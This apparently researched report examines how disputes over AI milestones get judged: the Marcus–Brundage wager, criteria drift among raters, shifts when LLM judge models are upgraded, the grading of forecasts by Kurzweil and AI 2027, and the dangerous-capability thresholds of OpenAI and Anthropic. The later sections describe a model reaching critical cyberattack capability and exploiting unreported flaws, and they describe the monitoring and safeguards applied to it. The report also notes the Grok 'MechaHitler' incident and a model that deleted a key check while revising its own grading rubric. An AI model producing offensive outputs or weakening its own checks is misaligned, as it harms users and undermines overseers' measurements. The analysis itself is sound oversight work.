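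When the models wrote from a prompt with instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratios were 0.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 0.13 for quality (below 1 means readers favoured the human passage). Lay readers had mixed preferences. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's passages, with odds ratios of 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality, and lay readers also shifted towards the AI's passages.

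Experts and the public disagreed about the prompted models, and the experts' verdict reversed when the models were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning and generation cost a median of $81 per author, far below the wager's $1 million guideline. A panel that saw only ordinary chatbot output might therefore underestimate what was feasible. The panel would still have to decide whether a model trained on one novelist's books was acceptable tailoring or a bespoke system.

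The study doesn't show that AI can write a Pulitzer-calibre book. The human competitors were trained writers rather than the prizewinners they imitated, and 450 words are too few to test a plot. A good imitation of an admired author may also lack the originality that August looks for.

"Pulitzer-calibre" and "Oscar-calibre" most naturally mean that people who know the field would consider the work a serious contender. That is a reason to use expert judges, but it would not settle disputes between them. A blind comparison would help, since participants in Porter and Machery's second study rated poems lower when they believed AI had written them. But well-read judges would recognise most recent winners, so the organisers would need unpublished human work of the same standard, which somebody would first have to identify.

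A Nobel-calibre discovery is difficult to judge in time, because scientists often need years to learn whether a result has changed their field and the judges expect to decide within months. One reader suggested that a specialised system such as AlphaFold, whose developers had just won a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, might qualify. But the task allows little or no human involvement, and people chose AlphaFold's problem and designed the system.

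Another of Litt's bets shows that people can sometimes agree that AI has met such a standard. In 2025, Tamay Besiroglu bet him that within five years AI could produce "Annals-quality" number theory papers, a reference to a leading mathematics journal, for at most $100,000 each. Litt had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. His concession is especially credible because he is an expert and had bet the other way. It is also evidence of rapid progress towards original research, though a paper can be good enough for a leading journal without shifting a paradigm.

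### How many tasks AI has completed

On September 2, 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He has an interest in the outcome, and he did not assess the tasks one by one. As general evidence, he mentioned that AI systems still make things up and do not write novels worthy of a Pulitzer.

At the end of 2025, Taylor gave a slightly higher count than Marcus did nine months later. Taylor found that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading comprehension task but could not do as many as four of the ten, and therefore marked as correct Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four that year. Marcus's count is lower despite nine months of rapid progress, probably because he reads the tasks more strictly.

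Answering questions about a new novel looks like the most likely success. The case for video games is also much stronger than when the bet began. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, described earlier, show that a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. But those games are far smaller than most commercial ones, and the task covers "almost any" new game. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a more definite standard for a similar forecast. An AI must play Pokémon or an equally difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training. A panel could borrow that standard, but might find it too easy or too narrow.

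By 2025, AI systems had produced computer-checkable proofs of Olympiad problems, and newer systems may well be able to handle research papers. But nobody appears to have published results from the 20-paper test. Software can check whether each case cited in a legal brief exists, so the remaining question would be how persuasive the arguments are.

The code task is harder to assess. METR's study of merged code found that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed automatic tests, but the models it tested are now old. The "bug-free" requirement may be the greater obstacle, since few human programmers could guarantee that 10,000 lines contain no bugs. A strict panel could reject code that companies would gladly use.

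None of the three prize-calibre tasks has as strong a claim. The best evidence on books comes from short imitations, and Litt's concession concerns papers, not major discoveries. Marcus and Brundage do not appear to have named any judges, though Marcus has said he will not be one, so nobody can yet study the judges' tastes the way traders study Alexander's. The panel's size and voting rule also seem undecided.

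### The same tasks with other judges

Forecasters expected AI to do much better on Marcus's 2022 list than in the wager. In an undated copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%. On a related Metaculus question, forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's five proposed tasks before 2030. They gave 99% for the novel and 90% for mathematical proofs.

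These forecasts are compatible because the 2022 list requires three tasks out of five, allows two more years and mentions no prizes. The forecasters could expect AI to pass Marcus's original test for AGI and still expect him to beat Brundage. The 90% forecast for mathematics stands out because Marcus and Brundage appear to place this task among the four at the limits of human ability.

Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* uses the novel task from the 2022 list, but the market's creator replaces Marcus as judge. The creator plans to choose a novel published after the model's training, include the whole text in the prompt and ask questions about it, so that the model can't rely on essays about a famous book. When one trader suggested asking why Lady Macbeth washes her hands, the creator replied that *Macbeth* and most of the analysis of it would be in the training data.

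The creator also ruled out long essays and interpreted "by 2029" as the end of that year. These rules remove several ambiguities, but the creator still chooses the novel, the questions and the acceptable answers. One trader had tried GPT-4 on a short story and was satisfied with its answers. Another thought the questions tested only surface understanding, so the two might have reached different verdicts on the same model. An undated copy of the market shows a price of 96%.

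Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* covers Marcus's later forecasts. Its creator plans to follow a "general consensus" when judging them and won't bet, because that standard is not well defined. The creator was wary of letting people grade their own predictions, since they may be too generous, of using a language model, which may make mistakes, and of polling traders, who have money at stake.

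A Manifold market gave a 28% chance that an AI would solve more than four of the wager's tasks in 2025. By Taylor's count, no AI had done so by the end of the year. Another Manifold market, on the wager itself, was at first based on an earlier version of Marcus and Brundage's discussion. A commenter on their announcement pointed out that the published terms were different, and the market's description had to be updated.

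## How standards shift while raters apply them

Marcus and Brundage revised two of their tasks after other people pointed out problems. Raters often notice such problems themselves, but only once they have started judging. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in nine people who build products with language models, and called it "criteria drift" (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024).

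### What the EvalGen participants changed

The nine participants were trying out EvalGen, a tool for checking large numbers of model outputs. A language model suggests criteria, such as a length limit, and the user edits the list. The model then writes several automatic checks for each criterion, as code or as instructions for another model. While these run, the user marks sample outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks whose results best match the user's marks.

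Participants had up to 40 minutes and a simple task. GPT-3.5 had picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each entity. It was instructed not to extract hashtags. Most participants started by choosing criteria, while two graded some outputs first. One participant who had not graded first said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

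Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

Hashtags caused another problem. Some outputs dropped the symbol and kept the name, so "#Nike" became "Nike", and one participant was no longer sure whether that was acceptable. A second participant wanted Nike left out altogether, while a third wanted it included without the symbol. EvalGen gave the second and third participants the same check, which only looked for the symbol and so suited only the one who wanted to keep the name.

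One participant twice marked an output bad just to be consistent with earlier marks. A rater's verdicts can therefore look stable after their opinion has changed.

Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them decide on their criteria. They conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria in advance. They also doubt that more time would help, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. The study was small and did not count how many verdicts changed, so it can't show how large the effect is. But experienced people changed their minds about proper nouns in tweets, so raters will probably also change their minds about what counts as a "high-quality" film.

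A small shift in standards can decide a close result. Suppose the editor in the short story test passes 50% of stories when she requires every scene to serve the plot, and 60% when she requires this only of most scenes. If she relaxes the rule halfway through, she passes 25 of the first 50 stories and 30 of the other 50, which exactly meets the pass mark of 55. If she had used one rule throughout, the system would have failed with 50 under the stricter rule or passed with 60 under the looser one. She could settle the rule beforehand on a trial batch that doesn't count, but a later system's stories may raise questions that the trial batch didn't.

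### Four causes of a changed verdict

A verdict can change for several reasons, each of which leaves different evidence. Raters may work out what they meant by their criteria, as the EvalGen participants did. They may also get tired or more lenient, the works they compare an output with may have improved, or somebody with a stake in the result may redefine success.

| Cause | What it would look like | How to check |
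|---|---|---|
| Raters learn what they meant | Early verdicts break a rule that the rater now states clearly | Have the rater regrade the early outputs under the final rule |
| Raters tire or grow lenient | The pass rate changes with an output's position in the pile | Place copies of the same outputs early and late, in a different order for each rater |
| The comparison class improves | An old output scores lower beside newer ones | Mix unlabelled old outputs into both a weak batch and a strong one |
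| An interested party redefines success | The rules change after a result, in that party's favour | Compare dated copies of the rules, and have outsiders apply both versions to the same outputs |

Regrading old outputs blind will show that a standard has changed, but often not why. An editor who rejects a story she accepted two years ago may have worked out what she dislikes, may have read better stories since, or may be in a worse mood. The other checks in the table help to separate these explanations. Blind regrading may also fail to expose someone with a stake in the result, who can apply a convenient new rule consistently. Raters may recognise an old model's style, in which case the regrading isn't blind.

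Expert verdicts vary a good deal even when the rules stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one from a recent paper in the researcher's field. The human idea was the same in both rounds, but the researchers were not told this in advance.

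The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance. Variation within individuals was much clearer. A person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could confidently treat the change as more than noise. Neither the idea's position in the survey nor the quality of the ideas before it significantly predicted its rating, so the study does not support tiredness or contrast within a session as causes. But with only seven ideas per round, it was a weak test of tiredness.

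The repeated idea served as an anchor, meaning an unchanged item that raters judge again. Subtracting the anchor's change from the change in the other scores gives an estimate of real improvement:

$$\text{improvement} = (\bar{s}_2 - \bar{s}_1) - (\bar{a}_2 - \bar{a}_1)$$

$\bar{s}_1$ and $\bar{s}_2$ are the average scores of the AI's outputs in the two rounds, and $\bar{a}_1$ and $\bar{a}_2$ are those of the anchor. If the AI's average score rose by 0.5 points and the anchor's rose by 0.44, the corrected improvement would be only 0.06. Zhang and colleagues had tuned their system to the first round of ratings, and its apparent gains disappeared once they made such a correction. Because the anchor's change was so uncertain, this is better evidence that nobody had demonstrated an improvement than that there was none.

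The comparison class can also change what a criterion means, even if nobody edits its wording. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this "semantic drift" and describes it in training, where a model's answers improve while they are being graded against a written rubric. It proposes measuring the drift as one minus the correlation between a criterion's original scores and its later ones. But if a rater started taking ten points off every output, the correlation would still be 1 and the measured drift zero. The measure can detect a change in which outputs a rater prefers, but a question with a pass mark also requires checking whether scores have risen or fallen overall.

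### When a new AI judge replaces an old one

Many developers now use language models as raters. These models don't get tired, but companies regularly replace or withdraw them, and a new version may apply the same written criteria differently.

*LLM Judges as Raters*, a preprint by an independent researcher (Sunkavalli, 2026), compared the scores that twelve models gave 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average scores from the harshest and the most lenient model were 219 points apart. All twelve models had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a judge by correlation would not have revealed the gap.

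Sunkavalli also used English essays that two trained human raters had each graded. The human raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages differed by 15% to 33%. The highest and lowest averages tend to be further apart when there are more raters, so this comparison favours the two human raters. After allowing for this, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters.

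Scores shifted in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, although its correlation with the human scores was slightly higher. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave 125 points more than Nova Lite. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years could therefore report a large decline in scores even if its pupils' writing had not changed.

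When Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed by their human scores but failed by Nova Lite's. Calibrating the model on 100 essays with human scores cut this to 10%, but another 16% then passed by Nova Lite's scores and failed by the human ones. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their raters, so some of the remaining disagreements may be due to the raters' errors.

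Some developers assume in their planning that newer judge models are stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by having three pairs of models score the same machine-learning research proposals.

| Old and new judge | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 37% |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | 0.11 lower, possibly by chance | 39% |
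| Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% |

In two of the three pairs, the newer judge was more lenient on these proposals than the older one, and in none was it clearly stricter. Three pairs are too few to establish a general trend, but they are enough to show that newer judges aren't always harsher. Some of the changes in the top 30% would probably have occurred even if the same model had scored the proposals twice.

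The average also hid the worst failure. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each. Zhang and Yang use an equation to separate this problem from an ordinary change in severity:

$$s_v(x) = g_v(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v)$$

The score $s$ that version $v$ gives to proposal $x$ depends on its assessments $z$ of criteria such as soundness and novelty, the weights $w$ it puts on them, an offset $b$, and a function $g$ that turns the result into a score. If only $b$ changes, all the scores move in the same direction and the proposals stay in the same order, so testers can recalibrate the scores. If $w$ changes, some proposals change order, and testers have to score everything again. If $g$ becomes nearly flat, as with Mistral, the scores contain almost no information and testers should not use the new judge for that task.

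Testers can check for these problems by having both versions of the judge score the same set of outputs, called anchors. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version shifts reliably, but the smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends anchors with fixed human labels, because their scores can change when the judge changes but not when the system under test does. The anchors should also resemble the real outputs, since a judge can shift by different amounts on different material. Gemma became stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on anchors that Zhang and Yang constructed, almost three times its shift on the ordinary proposals.

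A newer judge model is not necessarily more accurate. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that newer model versions were not consistently better at judging search results, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that few upgrades reliably raised accuracy. Changing the judge may affect how systems rank less than whether they reach a pass mark. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave most systems lower scores than GPT-5.4 mini did, but the two judges' rankings were similar, with correlations of 0.91 on one measure and 0.66 on another.

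### Does the written rubric hold the judge in place?

Dividing a vague criterion into narrow questions can make AI judges agree. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of programming tasks, three models from different companies graded the same responses using checklists of small, separate requirements. Cohen's kappa for each pair of models was between 0.74 and 0.84. In another test, one model graded the same responses five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the items.

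Whoever writes the checklist decides how strict it is. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports a test of an AI judge on answers that human annotators had rated faithful to their source documents. The judge passed 81% of them when it gave a single overall verdict, but only 41% when each answer had to pass every one of ten general checks. Requiring every check to pass makes a large difference because even if ten independent checks each wrongly reject only 8.5% of good answers, about 59% of them will fail at least one.

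Letting a model improve its own checklist can make the checklist worse by removing what it was most meant to test. In the same study, one rubric failed any report that omitted a real risk. A model revising the rubric deleted that check as "vague", and the share of unexpected omissions the rubric caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%.

A judge's verdict may also depend too little on the wording of the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept medical conversations and answers the same but reversed the criterion. The verdict should have reversed too, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite manual checks, but that is unlikely to explain such low figures. Clarifying a criterion will do little to control a judge that gives the same verdict when the criterion is reversed.

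### AI systems as resolvers

Resolving a forecasting question is usually a narrower task than rating a story, because the criteria specify what to look for. Bosse and colleagues built an automatic resolver for their 1,499 questions. It uses three copies of Gemini 3 Pro with web access, and adds Claude Opus 4.5 when they disagree. After a human expert rechecked 100 of the questions, the researchers estimated an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. About 71% of the 1,499 questions resolved No, so a program that always answered No would have been wrong nearly 30% of the time.

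The resolver was weakest at recognising questions that had no valid answer. Two of its four errors were wrong answers, and the other two were questions it should have annulled. It annulled only five of the 1,499 questions, all through Opus, although about 4% probably should have been annulled. Gemini tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

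This record is good enough to save a lot of work, since the expert took an average of 13 minutes per question. But Bosse and colleagues kept only questions that another AI agent had judged almost certain to be resolvable automatically, and few questions in the earlier sections would have passed that filter. An AI resolver could look up whether a song had entered the Billboard chart, but it would have to act as a rater to decide whether a film was "pretty good". If a question stayed open for several years, the model that resolved it might also differ from the one forecasters expected.

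### Volunteers grade Kurzweil

People who grade old forecasts have the same problem as other raters, because they often have to decide what a prediction meant before judging whether it came true. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, organised volunteers to grade them.

Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, 18 people from LessWrong and a Reddit forum on futurology volunteered to judge them, and nine took part. Each received the statements in a different random order, so that volunteers wouldn't all be tired when they judged the same statement. The verdicts were split roughly evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong considered pretty good for ten-year forecasts. But in *Call for volunteers assessing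 Kurzweil 2019*, he described the record as "much worse than [Kurzweil's] own self-evaluation".

A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that unclear writing could also cause the gap, so it doesn't prove that Kurzweil was dishonest. Volunteers who misunderstand a prediction in effect grade a different one, and most predictions chosen at random are false. Kurzweil knew what he had meant, which helped him read his predictions correctly but also let him choose the most favorable reading.

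To assess Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, Armstrong used 105 statements, which 34 volunteers graded from 1 (true) to 5 (false). They graded the statements in 2020 but were asked to judge the world as it had been in 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% impossible to decide, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Many of the failed predictions were about virtual reality, including one that phone calls would routinely project three-dimensional images of the caller.

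*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) links to the average and standard deviation of the grades for each statement, so readers can see where the volunteers disagreed. Some disagreement was probably unavoidable because not every statement was clear. One described an issue as harder to settle because learning made up a growing part of most jobs, and a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* could not tell what Kurzweil meant. The overall result is more reliable than any single verdict. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, mentions a separate review from 2022 that also found Kurzweil's predictions generally wrong.

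### AI 2027 and the choice of a baseline

AI Futures' *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI development month by month and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, during 2027. Its many numerical predictions made it easier to grade. Early in 2026, AI Futures graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

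The authors arrived at the 65% figure by grouping related predictions and then averaging the groups. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They rejected this method because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative. That argument is reasonable, and their choice made the forecast look less accurate, but they made it while grading.

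The forecasters' grade for their own forecast also depended on which version they used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on their published graph, which contained an error. The model may be a better record of what they believed, but a strict outside grader would probably use the graph because that is what readers saw.

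The hardest prediction to grade was how much AI would speed up AI research. After publishing the scenario, the authors learned of a METR experiment in which developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, so they lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025. Their new estimate for late 2025 was about as high as their original one for early 2025, so there seemed to have been almost no progress, even though the speedup had increased from the revised starting point. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that a very low score on this item mostly reflected the revision, not slow progress since early 2025.

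The qualitative predictions left more room for interpretation. The authors had predicted that AI companies would "frequently" update their models and judged that this had happened, but a reader objected that they had never defined the word. They had also predicted that no incidents would be as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. A possible counterexample was the "MechaHitler" incident with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The authors did not give a firm verdict, because the behaviour was partly prompted and a footnote in the original scenario had excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted. They wrote that exclusion before the incident, so it was not invented to save the prediction.

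Partial credit can also change a forecasting record. The State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits earn half a point. It publishes both figures, so readers don't have to accept the half-point value for partial hits.

### Marcus and his critic

Marcus made seven short predictions about AI in 2024. In *Review of past predictions*, he wrote that all seven were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3, a model announced that December. At his request, a critic graded the same seven and awarded 3.25 points, but added that four, and perhaps even five, would also be reasonable.

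Marcus and the critic agreed on most of the events but interpreted the predictions differently. One prediction was "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". OpenAI did not release GPT-5 in 2024, and Marcus said that this was the explicit yardstick he had chosen. The critic gave him no credit, arguing that o3 and other models that reason at length before answering were a massive advance even though they were not called GPT-5. Marcus has the better case if the words in brackets define the prediction, but not if they are only examples.

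A prediction of "modest profits, split 7–10 ways" raised a similar problem. The critic counted Nvidia, which was making enormous profits from AI chips, while Marcus excluded hardware companies. His original wording did not say so, but "split 7–10 ways" sounds like a reference to the companies that make the models. On "modest lasting corporate adoption", the critic pointed to how many companies were trying AI, and Marcus replied that trying AI is not adopting it. Nobody could have measured lasting adoption at the end of the same year.

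Marcus admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who had continued to fund OpenAI at much higher valuations than he expected. But on the disputed items, both he and his critic chose readings that supported their existing views of AI progress. Blind grading would be difficult here, since most people qualified to judge would recognise Marcus's predictions. It would have been better for someone else to write down, at the start of 2024, what each phrase meant.

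### Moved goalposts and poor proxies

In the same review, Marcus predicted that people would "play games to weaken the definition" of AGI, perhaps by defining it in financial terms. A more common complaint is that sceptics like him demand a harder test whenever AI is about to pass the old one.

Marcus's own challenges lend some support to that complaint. In 2024 he added a condition to his 2022 challenge to Musk, and his wager with Brundage is a much harder test for AI. But he wrote the prize criteria in response to a stronger claim from Musk, and the wager did not cancel the 2022 challenge. If a system meets that challenge, Marcus's reaction will be better evidence about the complaint than the existence of a harder list.

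People usually defend a new test by saying that the old one turned out to be a poor proxy. A pass is strong evidence of an ability only if systems without the ability rarely pass. Suppose people expect 90% of systems with common sense to pass a test, but only 5% of those without it. A system with common sense is then 18 times as likely to pass as one without it. If they later learn that half of the systems without common sense also pass, the ratio falls to 1.8, and it is reasonable to stop relying on the test.

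It is difficult to show that a system lacks an ability when it has passed a test for it. If a critic rejects the test only because an AI passed it, the argument is circular. METR's study of merged code provides independent evidence, because the maintainers' reviews are a reason to distrust automatic tests as a measure of usable code, regardless of one's hopes or fears about AI.

A critic's interests also affect how much to trust their objection to a test. When Kurzweil declined to count Eugene Goostman's success in 2014 as a pass of the Turing test, he made his own bet harder to win, so bias is an unlikely explanation. A sceptic who rejects a test just after losing deserves less trust, but may still be right. The EvalGen study gives some reason for sympathy, because people often don't know what a criterion leaves out until they see an output that meets it.

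Finding a flaw in a test should not change the result of a question based on it. The resolver can still declare that the system passed, and the critic can propose a better test for the next question. Litt and Christiano both conceded when AI met their terms, which left them free to argue about what the result meant without rewriting the bet.

Graders can make a similar commitment before the evidence arrives. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay on the path to AGI and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict, so readers can later check whether the grader keeps to those terms.

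## Developers' safety thresholds: "significant" uplift and "cannot rule out"

AI companies also commit to criteria before they have the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy that describes dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. In forecasting terms, the company writes the resolution criteria, runs the tests and resolves the question. It can also revise the criteria at any time, and a Yes resolution may delay one of its own products.

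### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two levels in each area. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". High models need safeguards before release, and Critical ones also need them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capabilities that call for stronger protection but does not use such levels.

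| Capability | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | The ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training |
| Helping experts make new ones | Critical: enabling "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | The ability to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts |
| Cyberattacks | High: automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | No separate threshold |
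| Speeding up AI research | High: like giving every researcher a very good mid-career assistant. Critical: a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | "Double the rate of progress", for reasons linked to AI |

Most of these qualifiers are not defined by a number, but several have a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline for new weapons. A fixed baseline matters because a model compared only with its predecessor might never look "significantly" more helpful, even if many small improvements had added up to a large one.

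The two companies also set very different standards for AI research. If AI doubled a company's rate of progress, that would meet Anthropic's threshold, but OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months.

OpenAI starts with automated tests, for which it chooses "indicative thresholds" in advance, meaning scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. Experts can then investigate further in "deep dives". Testers use the best tools available and a version of the model that almost never refuses, but OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because better elicitation may reveal more. The decision also relies on "holistic judgment", not on any single score. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has reached the level and recommends safeguards. The company's top leadership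 accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

Anthropic does not commit to particular tests, and wrote that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. Its experts write a risk report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

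### From "treated as High" to Critical

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose 'High' Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) reported OpenAI's warning about its upcoming models in December 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. This decision about safeguards did not require proof that the model had reached that level.

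A simple calculation shows why a company might do this. Let *p* be the probability that the model has reached the threshold, *C* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and *L* the loss from leaving out safeguards that were needed. The safeguards are worthwhile if

$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If the loss would be 20 times the cost, the company should add the safeguards whenever *p* is above about 5%. It could therefore reasonably treat a model as High while believing the model probably isn't. Anyone who counted the models treated as High to track AI progress would then overestimate that progress.

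OpenAI used similar reasoning for GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on August 7, it announced that it could not "rule out" the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The post gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

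Twenty-five days later, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

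These results are strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but the definition of Critical refers to "many" systems and flaws "of all severity levels", so OpenAI had to judge whether success on its examples would extend that far. Its public announcement was also slightly looser than the definition. The framework requires a model to work "without human intervention", while the announcement described Astra working "without a person guiding each step", which could allow occasional help.

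OpenAI had some reason to avoid the label, since the safeguards delayed parts of Astra's development and release. But the label could also be good advertising for a model sold partly on its abilities, so the fact that OpenAI accepted these delays isn't conclusive evidence that the judgement was right.

The difference between "cannot rule out" and "reached" mattered in practice because, under its framework, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, shows that some Astra training and testing continued under the stricter controls while much other work remained paused. A critic could object that this was not a complete halt, but OpenAI could answer that it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical and had already strengthened the controls.

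OpenAI released Astra on September 3. The company planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Significant help, but below the threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. However, it wrote in the model's system card, a safety report published with the release, that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

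Both statements can be true under the policy's current wording, which took effect a month later. The threshold concerns whether a model can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. To meet it, the model would have to enable a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs to complete a project for which the team would otherwise need to recruit such a specialist. A model could save the team a great deal of work without replacing the specialist.

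In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for capabilities that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. The current wording instead requires the model to replace an expert. A finding that a model significantly uplifts well-resourced groups therefore comes much closer to meeting the 2025 threshold than the current one.

The burden of proof had also moved. Under a May 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic had to show that a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds before releasing it with ordinary safeguards. The finding that Mythos 5 gave significant uplift would have been a reason to doubt that it met that standard. Under CB-2, however, the finding was not enough to establish that the model had crossed the threshold.

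The verdict had less practical effect than its wording suggests. Anthropic already uses strong protections against novices making known weapons. When a model crosses the threshold for new weapons, Anthropic commits to applying protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and to working on early detection and policy, but it does not have to stop releasing the model.

### One trial and two answers

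Nobody can safely test whether a team could build a new weapon with a model's help, so evaluators use substitute tests. In February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that addressed an easier question, whether AI helps novices. They asked 153 people with little experience to carry out a series of laboratory tasks. Some participants could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet.

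The primary measure was how many people completed the whole series of tasks. In the AI group 5.2% did (four people), compared with 6.6% in the internet group (five people). A later statistical model combined results from the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Changing the endpoint therefore changes the best estimate from slightly harmful to moderately helpful. Completing the series better reflects the threat, since a partly finished weapon may be useless, and the researchers chose it as the primary measure before seeing the results. Success on individual tasks is more informative if real attackers would have more time or could get help with the steps they failed.

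Neither estimate is precise. Because so few people finished, the 95% confidence interval for the primary result runs from AI making completion about a fifth as likely to making it almost three times as likely. Neither estimate proves "meaningful" help, which a company might require before it adds safeguards, or rules out a doubling of novices' success, which it might require before going without them. The trial tested older models and inexperienced people, so it also cannot show whether Mythos 5 helps a well-funded team.

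### When progress counts as doubled

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. A model might be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or Anthropic might "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI. In the second case, the baseline rate must be at least as high as the fastest earlier progress over three or more model generations. Automated research must also plausibly and substantially explain the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

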